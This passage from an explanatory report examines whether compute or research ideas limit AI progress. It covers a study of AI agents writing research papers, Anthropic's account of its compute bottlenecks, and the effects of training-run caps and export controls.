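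The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, except for one software fault that people had to fix. Of the eleven research collaborators who answered a question beforehand about likely failures, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The reviewers found a few results interesting but saw no substantial progress on either question.

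A shortage of compute does not explain these failures, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They proposed reasonable ideas, often similar to those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

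The agents rejected ideas on evidence that was too weak, even though they could have run better tests. The usual worry about small experiments is the opposite, that an idea looks good at small scale and then fails at large scale. Automated researchers with poor judgement could waste a fixed stock of chips by making either mistake.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software environment, and got similar results. They also note that much useful AI research may consist of improving a known score, which agents already do well. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. That figure measures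 labour and doesn't show how much compute the company saved.

### Whether ideas or compute are scarcer

Anthropic's account of its own work supports the view that compute limits research once little human labour is needed. Anthropic describes large-scale progress as mostly "a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results. It says that writing the code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute, and that its staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

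A company that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from having more. Extra research labour would help mainly by choosing better among those ideas or by reducing the compute each test needs. This fits the compute-bottleneck argument, but Anthropic does not give experiment compute as the only limit. Human review of AI-written code has also become a bottleneck, and the company still sees people as having an advantage in research judgement.

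Anthropic tested that judgement on 129 past research sessions, each at a point where a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other points where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, and the first set of cases was deliberately chosen to favour the AI. The improvement gives some hope that labour can save compute, but the models were still well short of reliably picking the best experiments.

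The company also describes most progress as incremental, with ideas like the transformer arriving years apart. An automated researcher could make many incremental improvements, but small runs often can't reliably measure gains of 10% or 20%. More agents would then produce more ideas but also increase the need for careful tests.

### Limits on training runs and chips

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP it gives for today's largest runs. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate a fixed cap would soon become ineffective, so they also recommend restricting algorithmic research, which they recognise would be controversial.

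The table shows how much the assumed rate affects the time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency under the cap | Gain after five years | Time until the capped run catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (estimate for small models) | 8-fold | 11 years |
| 1.9-fold (a doubling every 13 months) | 25-fold | 7 years |
| 3-fold (the usual assumption) | 243-fold | 4 years |
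| 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess for all training) | 100,000-fold | 2 years |

If past gains depended mostly on growing training runs, the two faster rates overestimate how quickly software would improve under a cap on run size. The cap would then also slow software progress, which would reduce the need to monitor or ban research. If most gains are independent of scale, the cap becomes less effective every year, and its supporters would have to keep lowering it or restrict research too.

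None of the four rates comes from runs near 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap. The two slower ones describe small models, and the two faster ones come from years when frontier runs were growing. Better data and post-training could also keep improving models below the limit. The optimistic reading of scale dependence also applies here, since researchers may not yet have found the best algorithms for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

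A cap on individual runs is also less restrictive than fixed hardware. It rules out the largest experiments, but companies could still buy more chips to run more automated researchers and more experiments below the limit. The cap would slow discovery most if researchers can recognise good ideas only in experiments above it.

By contrast, scale dependence would make it harder to carry out a policy of letting training runs grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is a proposal called AI 2040, under which runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. If important methods become more valuable with scale, larger runs would make them more obvious, so preventing their discovery would become steadily harder.

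Export controls limit a country's total stock of chips, so they affect experiments as well as final training runs. Josephson expects them to slow the discovery and testing of compute-dependent methods, but not to stop progress from methods that help at any scale. He adds that this progress makes it harder to define a compute threshold for regulation, because models below the threshold keep improving. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that governments also need ways to track algorithmic research.

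Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the speedrun shows what would happen if compute stopped growing everywhere. DeepSeek used methods other companies had developed, and speedrun contestants got most of their improvement from ideas they imported or adapted. Under export controls, companies elsewhere continue to scale up, and their published methods can reach the countries with fewer chips. A worldwide limit on compute would slow the growth of large-scale research everywhere, so it could reduce software progress more than experience with export controls suggests.
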